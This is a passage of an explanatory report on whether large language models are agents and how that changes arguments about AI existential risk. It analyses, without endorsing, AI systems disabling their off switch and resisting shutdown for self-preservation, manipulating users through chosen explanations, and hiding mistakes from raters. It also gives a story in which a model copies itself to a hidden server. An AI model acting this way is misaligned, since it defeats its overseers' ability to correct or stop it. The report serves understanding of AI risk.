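# Are large language models agents, and how did they change the debate about AI risk?

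## What does it mean to call an AI system an agent?

Large language models (LLMs) are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People who debate AI risk disagree over whether LLMs are agents, meaning that they act in pursuit of goals, or merely produce text. In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (Noahpinion, 2023), the economics writer Noah Smith argued that an LLM only produces text, does so only when a person prompts it, and cannot access a bank account unless engineers build and train it to do so. By contrast, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a university textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, treats it as fact that LLMs now act by running code, browsing the web and interacting with other programs.

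The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Smith was describing a model, while the textbook describes a model with other software built around it. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, written three years after the first post, Smith still thinks he was probably right about the LLMs of early 2023, but he has become much more worried about AI that could kill everyone.

### Models, tokens and products

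An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, trained to predict text. Most models are then trained further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is several. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", "Paris" gets a high probability and "cheese" a very low one. Separate software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of a few paragraphs takes hundreds of runs. Strictly speaking, according to the survey *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), a language model is only a conditional probability model.

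ChatGPT is a product, and the model is one part of it. The product also stores the conversation, feeds the model standing instructions written by the company, filters some requests, and often connects the model to tools such as a web browser. Van Duijn and colleagues call the code around the model a harness, and define an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. The same model can be used in many products, and a single product's autonomy can vary from one request to the next. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents and graded their autonomy from level 1, where the user directs everything, to level 5, where the user only watches. Ordinary chat is at level 1, while a "deep research" mode in the same product can be anywhere from level 3 to level 5. Staufer, Feng and colleagues worry that users of such a product may not foresee which requests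 will trigger consequential actions. Whether ChatGPT is an agent therefore depends on which mode and tools it is using.

### Three meanings of "agent"

The answer depends on how one defines an agent. The standard textbook of the field, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, uses a very broad definition: anything that can be viewed as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists this definition alongside six others from computer science. A thermostat qualifies, since it has a thermometer and a switch, and a chatbot does too if messages count as surroundings. A definition this broad is convenient for teaching but does not settle arguments about danger. Some authors define agents more narrowly; Van Duijn and colleagues, for instance, require that a system use feedback to change how it acts, which excludes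 an ordinary thermostat because it always follows the same rule.

A different meaning comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system's behaviour by assuming that it has a goal and does whatever would serve that goal, given what it knows. For example, someone can predict that a chess program will make strong moves by assuming that it is trying to win, without reading its code. According to *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), anyone who accepts Dennett's criterion should treat the usefulness of such predictions as good evidence that the system really is an agent. The same work also describes the opposing doubt that a trained system may only be producing outputs that statistically fit its inputs, without any beliefs or desires.

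This goal-directed sense has the advantage that one can measure it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal. They express it as a ratio:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

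Suppose random choices would earn 50 points on a task, and a system that could earn 90 earns 70. Its goal-directedness is the 20 points it gained over random choice divided by the 40 it could have gained, or 0.5. The ratio measures how fully a system uses its skill, regardless of how skilled it is, so a weak system that does everything it can scores 1, more than a highly skilled system that stops halfway.

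Many philosophers use a more demanding definition, on which an agent must have goals of its own, as a hungry animal does. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply a similar standard to ChatGPT and conclude that it is a "library-that-talks", a conversational automaton without autonomous agency. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, find the case of LLMs with tools and memory less clear. Such systems store goals, retrieve them and break them into smaller ones, but the goals all derive from a prompt that a human wrote. They think that whether such systems count as agents depends on how demanding a notion of agency one holds. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) objects to ruling machines out in advance and offers a model of agency that is based on how a system is embedded in its environment and requires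 neither life nor consciousness.

The goal-directed sense is the most useful of the three for questions about danger. A system that reliably finds the steps to a target can do the same damage whether the target came from evolution, its own reflection or a sentence somebody typed. This report therefore defines an agent as a system that chooses actions because of their expected effect on a goal. This is slightly stricter than Dennett's test, because a river is easy to predict as if it were looking for the sea, but it doesn't compare routes. "Agentic" means having the properties of an agent to some degree, and that degree matters more than whether the system is called an agent.

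### Agency as a matter of degree

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) treat agency as a matter of degree and don't draw a line between agents and other systems. They name four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially when they occur together. Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no person in between. Goal-directedness, in their usage, is the degree to which the system behaves as if it were designed to achieve a measurable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over a long period.

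Chan and colleagues illustrate degrees of agency with a literature review. With a search engine, a researcher types the queries, opens the papers, follows the references and writes the review. A more agentic system takes only the topic and does the searching and compiling itself, so the researcher no longer chooses which papers to include. Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, in the sense of running for a long time without an operator. They argue that many factory robots have a lot of autonomy but no agency, because the robots work within the factory and affect only the product they make.

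Some scholars object to calling AI systems agents because they think the term hides the people who build and deploy the systems. Chan and colleagues share this worry but favor using the term. An employer can be liable for harm done by a carelessly hired employee, even though the employee is an agent rather than a tool. Chan and colleagues reject the belief that developers fully control what a trained system does.

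Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, of Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind, grade AI systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction, and its levels follow the scale engineers use for self-driving cars. A system at A.1 can carry out a single automated task. At A.3 it operates mostly on its own but relies on a person for critical decisions, at A.4 it does everything itself under certain conditions, and at A.5 nobody oversees it. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. A system with a limited set of actions scores E.1 inside a simulation, E.2 if its effects must pass through people, and E.3 in the physical world. A system with comprehensive control of a physical environment scores E.5. Goal complexity starts at GC.1, where a system pursues one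 goal directly. At GC.4 it balances and sequences many subgoals, and at GC.5 it generates its own goals without limit. Generality runs from a single task (G.1) to the full range of human cognitive work (G.5).

The two schemes only partly overlap. A thermostat is strongly goal-directed in Chan and colleagues' sense, because it behaves exactly as if somebody had designed it for a measurable objective, but it ranks lowest for goal complexity. None of their four characteristics corresponds to generality. The efficacy scale also misses some cases. An agent that deletes a company's database does so without a human intermediary and without touching a physical object, so it fits neither the "mediated" column nor the "physical" one.

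Staufer and colleagues turned these ideas into a practical test for their index. To qualify, a product had to complete at least three tool calls on its own from a high-level instruction, have write access to a computer, choose its own tools and handle tasks that were not fully specified. Write access is especially important because a chatbot mostly does harm when a user acts on what it wrote, for example by running malicious code, whereas an agent can break into a website itself. This report uses "direct control" to mean the power to change equipment, accounts or data without a person approving each step.

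### Five systems compared

The table grades five systems on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales and adds a column for direct control. The grades for the chess program, the chatbot and the coding agent are the ones Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave to similar systems, respectively the Go program AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. They did not grade a thermostat or a grid controller, so the grades in those two rows are based on an interpretation of their level descriptions. The grid controller is conventional software that adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds to keep the grid's frequency steady.

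| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Direct control over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A.1 | E.3 | GC.1 | G.1 | The heating in one building |
| Chess program | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 | Pieces on a simulated board |
| Chatbot without tools | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 | Nothing outside the conversation |
| Coding agent | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 | Files, programs and any account it can reach |
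| Automatic grid controller | A.4 | E.4 or E.5 | GC.1 | G.1 | The output of power stations |

The chatbot and the grid controller are nearly opposites. The controller changes the physical world all day without anyone approving each adjustment, but it pursues a single numerical target and cannot plan, write a letter or explain a joke. The chatbot can write letters, explain jokes and do much else, but it needs a person to carry out any physical action, even switching off a lamp. Adding up the four grades gives 10 for the chatbot and 10 or 11 for the controller, so a single score for "agency" would make the two look alike and hide the differences that make them dangerous or harmless.

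Some of these grades are questionable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the efficacy scale only as a heuristic, and it gives a thermostat the same grade as a coding agent because the thermostat acts on physical things. They mention critical infrastructure controllers as an example of E.5, but a device that can only make small adjustments to generators within fixed limits fits E.4 better. The grades for the chatbot and the coding agent are also for models from 2022 and 2024. A current model would get a higher grade for goal complexity, and probably for generality, even in a plain chat window, but it would stay at E.2 without tools.

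The step from chatbot to coding agent matters most for LLMs because the same model can appear in both rows. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a model's profile may vary hugely with the tools and environment people give it. Permissions also affect the profile. Staufer and colleagues found that coding agents run from a command line ask for confirmation before sensitive steps such as editing files. A user who turns those confirmations off moves the agent towards A.4 without changing the model.

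### Existential catastrophe and recoverable disaster

How much this should worry people depends on the harm they have in mind. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a loss of humanity's prospects that is as permanent as extinction. A disaster can kill huge numbers of people without meeting this definition. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in about five years, but the population recovered over the next two centuries. A months-long blackout across a continent would stop water pumps, hospitals and food deliveries and might kill millions, but people elsewhere would survive and could help rebuild.

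An existential catastrophe does not have to kill anyone either. Smith distinguishes AI that would kill humanity from AI that would leave it "comfortably impotent", a future he finds a little sad but not frightening. That future would arguably meet the definition above if the impotence were permanent, so that people could never again decide their own future or switch off the systems that decided it for them. People who agree on every technical fact can still disagree about how bad this would be, because the answer depends on their values.

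The distinction matters to the claim that AI in power grids deserves more worry than chatbots do. Someone who makes this claim may be right about which is more likely to cause deaths over the next ten years, but that would not show anything about extinction, since people can normally repair a failed grid. Smith's 2023 argument has the opposite limit. It concerns only the end of humanity, so any number of frauds or break-ins carried out with an LLM's help would not refute it.

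## Why did earlier arguments about AI risk assume an agent?

The best-known arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe are older than ChatGPT and other LLM chatbots. These arguments are about agents largely because the people who put them forward defined AI as something that pursues goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made one of the first such arguments in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). In the *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his talk on that paper, he defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He said he did not care what the goal was, or whether the system ran on neural networks or something else.

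Treating AI as an agent was common at the time. Burden and colleagues (2023) write in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that AI researchers of the 2000s increasingly modelled their systems as rational agents, and that people who worried about risk did the same. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) traces this model to an idealised picture of human decision makers. The model appeals to people trying to predict machines that do not exist yet, because if a system pursues its goal effectively, they can guess some of what it will do without knowing how it works.

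### How a harmless goal leads to conflict

Omohundro's example is a robot that plays chess. He assumes that it maximises expected utility, meaning it gives every possible outcome a number (the utility), weights each number by how likely the outcome is, and picks the action with the highest total. He drew on a theorem in economics to argue that advanced AI would work this way. The theorem holds that an agent can lose resources for nothing if it does not act as if it were maximising expected utility. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up time and fuel without being better off. Omohundro expected that an AI able to rewrite itself would find and remove such flaws.

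In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro considers a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. More computing power would help it win, as would money for chess books and tutors, so he argues that it would have reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would also have reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, since it can't win games if it is unplugged. If one engineer kept trying, the robot would have reason to kill that engineer, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

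The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made the argument more general. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might have calculating digits of pi as its only final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, not wisdom or kindness. He claims only that such combinations are possible, not that they would all be equally easy to build.

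His other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that very different final goals give an agent the same subgoals. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping its present goals, improving its own thinking, getting better technology and acquiring resources. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file their tax returns to stay out of trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

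A modest goal may not remove the problem. An agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then use more resources to check that there were 32, and then check again. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but if checking had no downside for the agent and nothing else served its goal better, it would never have a reason to stop.

Bostrom also limits the argument. He ties the reason to survive to goals that extend into the future. Software that can copy itself may not care what happens to any one copy, as long as something with the same goals keeps running. An agent that has equally powerful rivals, or that lacks the technology to gather resources efficiently, might find expansion not worth the effort. Bostrom also sees less pressure than Omohundro does for an agent to be perfectly rational. An agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability could lose money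 to a clever bookmaker, but it has little reason to fix those beliefs if it never expects to meet one.

The early arguments added a claim about power to explain how an AI that resists being switched off could end humanity. Burden and colleagues summarise the version that was standard up to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) roughly as follows: progress in AI makes a sudden jump, the jump produces one goal-directed system able to dominate the world, and almost any goal would lead that system to take resources that people need to live. They consider the sudden jump unnecessary to the argument, since other writers have described ways that many AI systems could gradually take control.

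### The off switch in numbers

Omohundro (2016) says in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that the step about the off switch is simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew to explain to friends. An article in Scientific American uses the example of a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. Suppose the robot values fetching the coffee at 1 and failing at 0, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. It can disable the switch first, which takes time and effort worth 0.01 but makes success certain.

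Expected value if it leaves the switch alone: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90

Expected value if it disables the switch: 1 − 0.01 = 0.99

The robot disables the switch without fearing death or wishing anyone harm, and it would do the same if its task were curing a disease. With these values, it disables the switch whenever the chance of a shutdown is greater than the utility it loses by preventing one, so even a 2% chance would be enough.

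The result depends on three assumptions. First, the robot predicts what would happen with and without the switch and compares the two outcomes. Second, its only goal is the task. If it also counted disobedience as a loss of 0.2, disabling the switch would be worth 0.79, and it would leave the switch alone. Third, it can reach the switch, since otherwise the 0.99 is not available to it. A later section describes experiments that test whether present-day LLM agents meet these assumptions.

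The assumption that the robot cares only about its task looks like the easiest to change. A designer could make the robot assign a value *u* to being switched off. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.9 + 0.1*u*, which is more than 0.99 when *u* is above 0.9. But if *u* is above 1, the robot would rather be switched off than fetch the coffee, so it has a reason to misbehave until somebody switches it off. The designer therefore has to choose a value between 0.9 and 1.

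Suppose the coffee machine is unreliable, and the robot has only an 80% chance of success even if nobody interferes. The same calculation now gives a safe range of 0.7 to 0.8. A robot built with a value of 0.95, which worked well before, would try to get itself switched off at once. The right value changes with the robot's chances, which the designer cannot know in advance for every situation. Burden and colleagues describe a more general result by Nate Soares and others, in which a system resists shutdown if it is worth too little and provokes it if it is worth too much. A system designed to be indifferent to shutdown has an incentive to take large risks and then force a shutdown unless things turn out very well.

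### Three properties that make an agent dangerous

In a report first circulated in 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith restated the argument in a way that depends less on utility functions. He names three properties a system would need in order to be a threat.

Advanced capability means the system outperforms the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy and persuasion. Agentic planning means it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means this model represents, with reasonable accuracy, the consequences of gaining or keeping power over people and the environment.

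Real chess programs show why strategic awareness belongs on the list. A strong program plans many moves ahead and plays better than any human, but it models only the board and pieces. It doesn't represent the computer it runs on or the person who could unplug it, so it can't compare a future in which it is running with one in which it isn't. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous because he gave it knowledge of the world outside the game.

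Carlsmith thinks that systems with all three properties will tend to seek power by default, because power is useful for almost any objective. Burden and colleagues recount how the researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned this kind of inference. Most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's windows leave at least one open, but that doesn't make aeroplanes likely to fly with open windows, because engineers choose to have them closed. Similarly, the fact that most possible goals would lead an agent to seek power is weak evidence about the goals developers will actually give it. If AI improves gradually, developers can notice bad behaviour in weaker systems and correct it. Garfinkel also points out that understanding what people want is part of what makes a system capable, so a highly capable system is less likely to badly misunderstand its instructions than the early arguments suggest.

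This is a good objection to treating catastrophe as the automatic result of building a capable agent, but it is less reassuring about whether developers will succeed. Developers cannot see a trained network's goals by looking at it, as an aircraft engineer can see whether a window is open. Burden and colleagues add that the ability to deceive might improve suddenly even if everything else improved gradually, in which case weaker systems would not have given the warning Garfinkel's argument relies on.

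### AI that only gives advice

One old proposal for avoiding the dangers of agents is to build an oracle instead, an AI that only answers questions. Most of its critics imagined an oracle as still an agent, but one with a narrow goal (giving correct answers) and no way of affecting the world except through those answers. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern Branwen, 2016) summarises the advantages of oracles that Bostrom describes in *Superintelligence*. People can isolate oracles from other computers, and for some kinds of problem a person can easily check an answer even if it was very hard to find. For example, it is hard to find the two prime numbers that multiply to a given large number, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying.

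Bostrom worries that an oracle whose goal is to give correct answers has a reason to steer its users towards easy questions, and to simplify or control the world to make it easier to predict. He also worries that its idea of what counts as staying inside its box may change as it learns more, and that even an oracle that works perfectly can serve an owner with bad intentions. The best reply to the worries about steering and control is to use the oracle only where people can check its answers. That rules out much of what people want an oracle for, such as advice on how to run an economy, which nobody can easily check.

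Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought this whole discussion had missed a safer option. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute assumed any advanced AI would be an agent. People had often referred him to Omohundro's paper for an argument that AI would have certain goals, but he found that the paper's definition of AI already included having goals.

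Karnofsky's alternative is "tool AI", and his example is Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can ignore it. An agent and a tool can both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool shows the user the action, its likely consequences and the alternatives. Since the tool isn't instructed to make anything happen in the world, Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone. He thought most software already worked this way or easily could, and that a very capable tool could help people work out how to build a safe agent.

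The proposal depends on the premises that programmers can separate the calculation from the action and that displaying a result is harmless. Some people had challenged the first premise by telling Karnofsky that a tool would need to gather data, which is itself a kind of action. He answered that the tool could treat its data as fixed and recommend what else people should collect. The most effective attack by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, was on the second premise.

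Many answers are harder to understand than a route on a map. Yudkowsky gave the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, where the full explanation of why a move is best is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Similarly, a tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer when no biologist can confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. The programmers could require explanations that users understand, but the tool would then have to predict how users will react to each explanation and choose among them on that basis. It would again be a system that selects its outputs for their effects, in this case on a person.

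Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show how that might go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself. The disease is gone at no cost, and the prediction was accurate. *Tools versus agents*, another reply to Karnofsky, describes an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and proposes two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Any user would reject the first plan if the AI's summary described it plainly. But as Branwen notes, citing Stuart Armstrong, a summary may leave out the drawback that matters most to people, or present the plan in the most attractive light.

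Karnofsky could reply that a tool does not have to choose its explanations this way, because it could print the same kind of table however the user is likely to react. This would remove the incentive to manipulate, but it would not help a user who cannot understand the table and follows the advice anyway. Tool AI is therefore most convincing for uses like Google Maps, where the user can judge the answer, and least convincing for the superhuman science and strategy that made people worry about advanced AI. Yudkowsky left open whether some version of tool AI might be the best design.

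### Pressure to turn tools into agents

People may not be content with tools, even if tools are safer. Yudkowsky observed that a lot of software already acts without showing anybody a suggestion first, as when a computer reallocates its memory or a car adjusts its fuel mixture. Branwen turned this into a general argument that agents will outcompete tools, for two reasons.

One reason is economic. People are slow and expensive, and a process that waits for them can only get so fast. If a human supervisor takes up half the time of each trading decision, making the trading program infinitely fast would only double the speed of the process. A competitor who removes the supervisor does not have this limit. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where human players work with chess programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders,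 but later they mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By around 2007, according to Branwen, players were increasingly losing because of their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

The other reason is that acting helps a system learn. A system that can run its own experiments, choose which data to study and look things up will usually learn more from the same effort than one that is limited to what people give it. Branwen also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose to only communicate, so it can match the tool where action is useless and beat it where action helps. He adds that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn to recognize when acting does not help, and enough time to benefit from its exploration.

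The economic argument is the more convincing of the two. Staufer and colleagues documented thirty commercial agents, which shows that companies build agents when they can and that customers use them. The argument about learning relies on too broad a use of the word "agent". Some of Branwen's examples are choices inside a single calculation, such as which part of an image a network should process most carefully. A network can make such choices without pursuing any goal in the outside world, so these examples do not show that the best systems will have the kind of agency that leads them to resist being switched off.

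Karnofsky had anticipated the economic argument in his 2012 post. He wrote that if people build dangerous agents to get ahead of their rivals, the remedy is to stop them from launching such systems. A theory of how to make agents friendly would not help, he argued, because people in a hurry would ignore it. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may delay the shift to agents, but he doesn't expect the economic pressure to go away. Here they disagree less about AI than about whether governments and companies can hold back from something profitable.

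### Many narrow services

Drexler rejected a different part of the classical picture, the idea that advanced AI would be a single mind. In his "Comprehensive AI Services" model, as Burden and colleagues describe it, advanced AI consists of many services, each performing a limited task with limited resources. One service might design a computer chip, while another tests the design and a third estimates what it would cost to make. Together, the services could do better than humans at a very wide range of work. Drexler expected such services to arrive before any general agent, and he recommended them because he thought they would be safer.

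The limit on resources is important for safety. Bostrom's paperclip maker has a limited goal but never stops, because nothing limits the resources it can use to check its work. A service with a fixed amount of resources and a deadline has to stop when it reaches either limit, and it has much less to gain from staying switched on.

The proposal assumes that people can divide valuable work into separate pieces. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that many complex tasks do not divide easily. Running a company is a plausible example, because decisions about staff, products and money depend on one another. Burden and colleagues add that in deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks, training one system to do a whole task usually works better than assembling a system from parts that people designed separately. If so, general agents will outcompete collections of services once companies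 can build such agents. Burden and colleagues still think the services would be valuable in the meantime, because they could help researchers design safe general agents.

LLMs partly match both sides of this dispute. A single model can write code, translate and give medical advice, which is the kind of generality Ngo expected. But a request in an ordinary chat is a limited task that ends once the model has answered, much like a job for one of Drexler's services.

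## Is a language model on its own an agent?

The training of a plain text predictor does not reward it for affecting anything, which is the main reason to doubt that it is an agent. But the models behind chatbots have also gone through reinforcement learning (RL), which can reward an output for its consequences.

### Pretraining rewards prediction

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token of text that already exists. For a text made of the tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, training adjusts the numbers in the network to make the following sum, called the loss, as small as possible:

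loss = Σₜ −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, given all the tokens before it. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and lower probabilities add more. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.61. In an example from Barandiaran and Almendros, an untrained network might continue "Elephants don't play" with "purple", when the correct word is "chess". An algorithm works out which small change to each number in the network would have made "chess" more likely, and makes those changes. It then repeats this with other text, about 300 billion tokens for GPT-3.

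Suppose the training text contains a conversation in which Mia asks Tom how his trip was, Tom answers "Terrible", and Mia says "What happened?" The model has learned from similar conversations that people in Tom's position say "Fine" 60% of the time and "Terrible" 40% of the time. "Fine" would make the rest of the conversation easier to predict, because Mia would almost certainly say "Good". After "Terrible" she could say many things, and the model gives "What happened?" only a 10% chance.

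If each reply counts as one token, the loss on the two replies is −ln 0.4 − ln 0.1 = 0.92 + 2.30 = 3.22. Now suppose the model puts 99% on "Fine", as if to steer Tom towards the easier conversation. The text still has "Terrible", which the model now gives only 1%, and Mia's next line is as hard to predict as before, so the loss rises to 4.61 + 2.30 = 6.91. The model's prediction never enters the text, so it cannot make a later line easier to predict. Over many such conversations, the model gets the lowest average loss by giving "Fine" a probability of 60%, the share of people who say it.

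Later lines affect how the network learns to process earlier ones. If Tom mentions a train, and this helps to predict something he says a page later, training favours a network that keeps track of the train. This changes what the network computes but has no effect on what Tom says. Companies also train new models on text that older models wrote, so one model's output can shape another model's training. This doesn't affect the older model's own pretraining, which ended before it wrote anything.

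### What instruction training and RL add

A model that has only been pretrained is not a good assistant. Given the question "How was your trip?", it might continue with a second question, because such questions often come from surveys. In instruction training, the company collects instructions with good answers and trains the model to predict the answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that the sum usually covers only the answer's tokens. The answers are again fixed text, so training still doesn't reward the model for the effects of its answers. Instruction training mainly changes whom the model imitates. It now replies to the question about the trip as a helpful assistant would, whereas before it might have continued the text as a survey, a novel or an advertisement.

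In RL, the model writes the text itself, and a person or a program then gives the text a score. Training tries to make the expected score as large as possible:

expected score = Σ p(y) × R(y), summed over every possible sequence of outputs y

R(y) is the score for the whole sequence, and p(y) is the probability that the sequence occurs. The important difference from pretraining is that p(y) depends on the model, because the model's outputs now help determine what happens next.

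Suppose that in the conversation about the trip, the model writes Tom's line and another program writes Mia's reply. The developer gives one point if Mia replies "Good" and none otherwise. Mia says "Good" 90% of the time after "Fine" and never after "Terrible". The expected score is 0.9 times the probability of "Fine", so training pushes that probability from 60% towards 100%, however the trip went. Training now rewards the model for Tom's line based on Mia's later reply, which the model does not write, and this cannot happen in pretraining.

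Different kinds of RL assign this credit differently. One common method has the model write several complete answers to the same question, then makes every token in the answers that score above average more likely and every token in those that score below average less likely. A pointless remark in a right answer therefore gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. Barandiaran and Almendros attribute the success of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, to this kind of comparison between whole chains of reasoning. They also describe a more precise method, in which people label individual steps of reasoning as correct or incorrect and a second model learns from those labels to score each step.

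Reinforcement learning can reward a model for the immediate or later effects of its actions, depending on what is scored. If people rate single replies, the model is rewarded for each reply's effect on the rater, so a reply that hides a mistake can score well if the rater doesn't notice. If the model is scored only at the end of a long task, early steps can be rewarded for making later ones possible.

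### Why the training objective need not be the model's goal

Training software uses the loss in pretraining, and the score in RL, to change the network. The network does not need to contain anything that represents either quantity, so a model could be trained to predict text or to get a high score without having that as a goal. Evolution similarly favoured animals that left many descendants, but people do not usually choose their meals in order to have more children, and many use contraception.

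A model whose goal was accurate prediction would also have reason to steer every conversation towards small talk, or to repeat one word for pages, because this would make the rest of the text it generates easier to predict. Pretraining never rewards this, because the model's outputs do not become part of the training text, so there is little reason to expect such a goal to develop. Models do sometimes repeat themselves, but a habit of copying earlier words would also explain that.

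A model could have goals even if it only predicts the next token. Arguing otherwise is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the "Re-description Fallacy". Models do predict tokens and multiply matrices, but these descriptions don't specify which mechanism inside the network produces the predictions. For example, the best way to predict a strong chess player's moves may be to work out which moves are good. A network could therefore learn to search for ways to reach a goal even if it was trained only to predict.

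RL leaves a similar uncertainty. A model that has learned to say "Fine" may have a habit of giving cheerful answers, or it may compare how Mia will react to each answer. Both would get the same score in training. An experimenter could tell them apart by telling the model that Mia now dislikes "Fine" and says "Good" only after a frank answer. A model with the habit will still say "Fine", while one that chooses answers for their effects will switch. Only a model that chooses answers for their effects fits this report's definition of an agent, and it could do so in a plain chat window, where its only actions are words. A later section describes behavioural tests of LLM agents.

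### A story that runs as commands

People who agree about how training works still disagree about what it produces. One example helps compare their views. Suppose a pretrained model has no goal of its own, and someone asks it to continue a story about a computer program whose owners plan to delete it. In the story, the program secretly copies itself to another machine, and the model writes the commands the program types. A careless engineer has connected the model to software that runs any command in the text. One command finds a server with free space, and another copies the model's files there. There is now a second copy of the model that its owners do not know about, even though the model did not want to survive.

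Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, would describe this as role-play. They combine two metaphors. In the simpler one, a chatbot plays a character, as an actor does. In the other, which they credit to the pseudonymous writer Janus, a simulator can produce any number of characters, or "simulacra". The simulator is the model together with the software that picks each token and adds it to the text, and the characters exist only while the simulator runs.

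According to the simulator view, the program in the story has a goal only in the way Macbeth has one, and the model has no goal at all. The model is often compared to the laws of physics, which apply equally to a fox and the rabbit it chases. The same model can write both sides of an argument, or write a villain's defeat as fluently as his victory. Two characters in one scene may want opposite things, so it would be strange to say that the model wants whatever its current character wants.

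Shanahan and colleagues prefer to describe the model as a simulator where "role-play" would suggest an actor who has studied one part in advance. They illustrate the difference with the game of 20 questions, in which a player asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A person would choose an object at the start, but the chatbot just gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up, the chatbot may name a teapot. If the player then regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that fits the same answers equally well. The chatbot never chose an object, and each answer just narrowed the range of possible ones.

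Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot's character works in the same way. The company's hidden instructions describe a helpful assistant, but many characters fit that description, and the conversation narrows them down or replaces the description. This would explain why Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and declared its love to others in February 2023. The researchers think such conversations show that the model can produce disagreeable characters, but don't reveal its true self, because it doesn't have one.

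In the example of the copied files, this account predicts that if the copying fails, the model will continue with whatever plausibly comes next in the story. The model may write a second attempt, since a clever program would probably try another server, or it may write that the owners catch the program. The character's persistence therefore depends on the story, which makes it less dependable than that of Omohundro's chess robot. This offers little reassurance if the first attempt works. Shanahan and colleagues accept that once a chatbot can send email or access a bank account, the difference between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot". They also point out that the AI that turns on people to save itself is a familiar character from films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*, so a model has plenty of examples to follow.

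Their account is about models that have not gone through RL. They say RL's effect on the metaphor is unclear and suggest that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down. One reason to expect this is that if developers reward a model for finishing tasks, a continuation in which the character finds another way to finish scores higher than one in which it gives up. Training then makes success more likely than an equally plausible failure. Such a model is less like the laws of physics, because it favours some outcomes over others.

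### Models of the people who wrote the text

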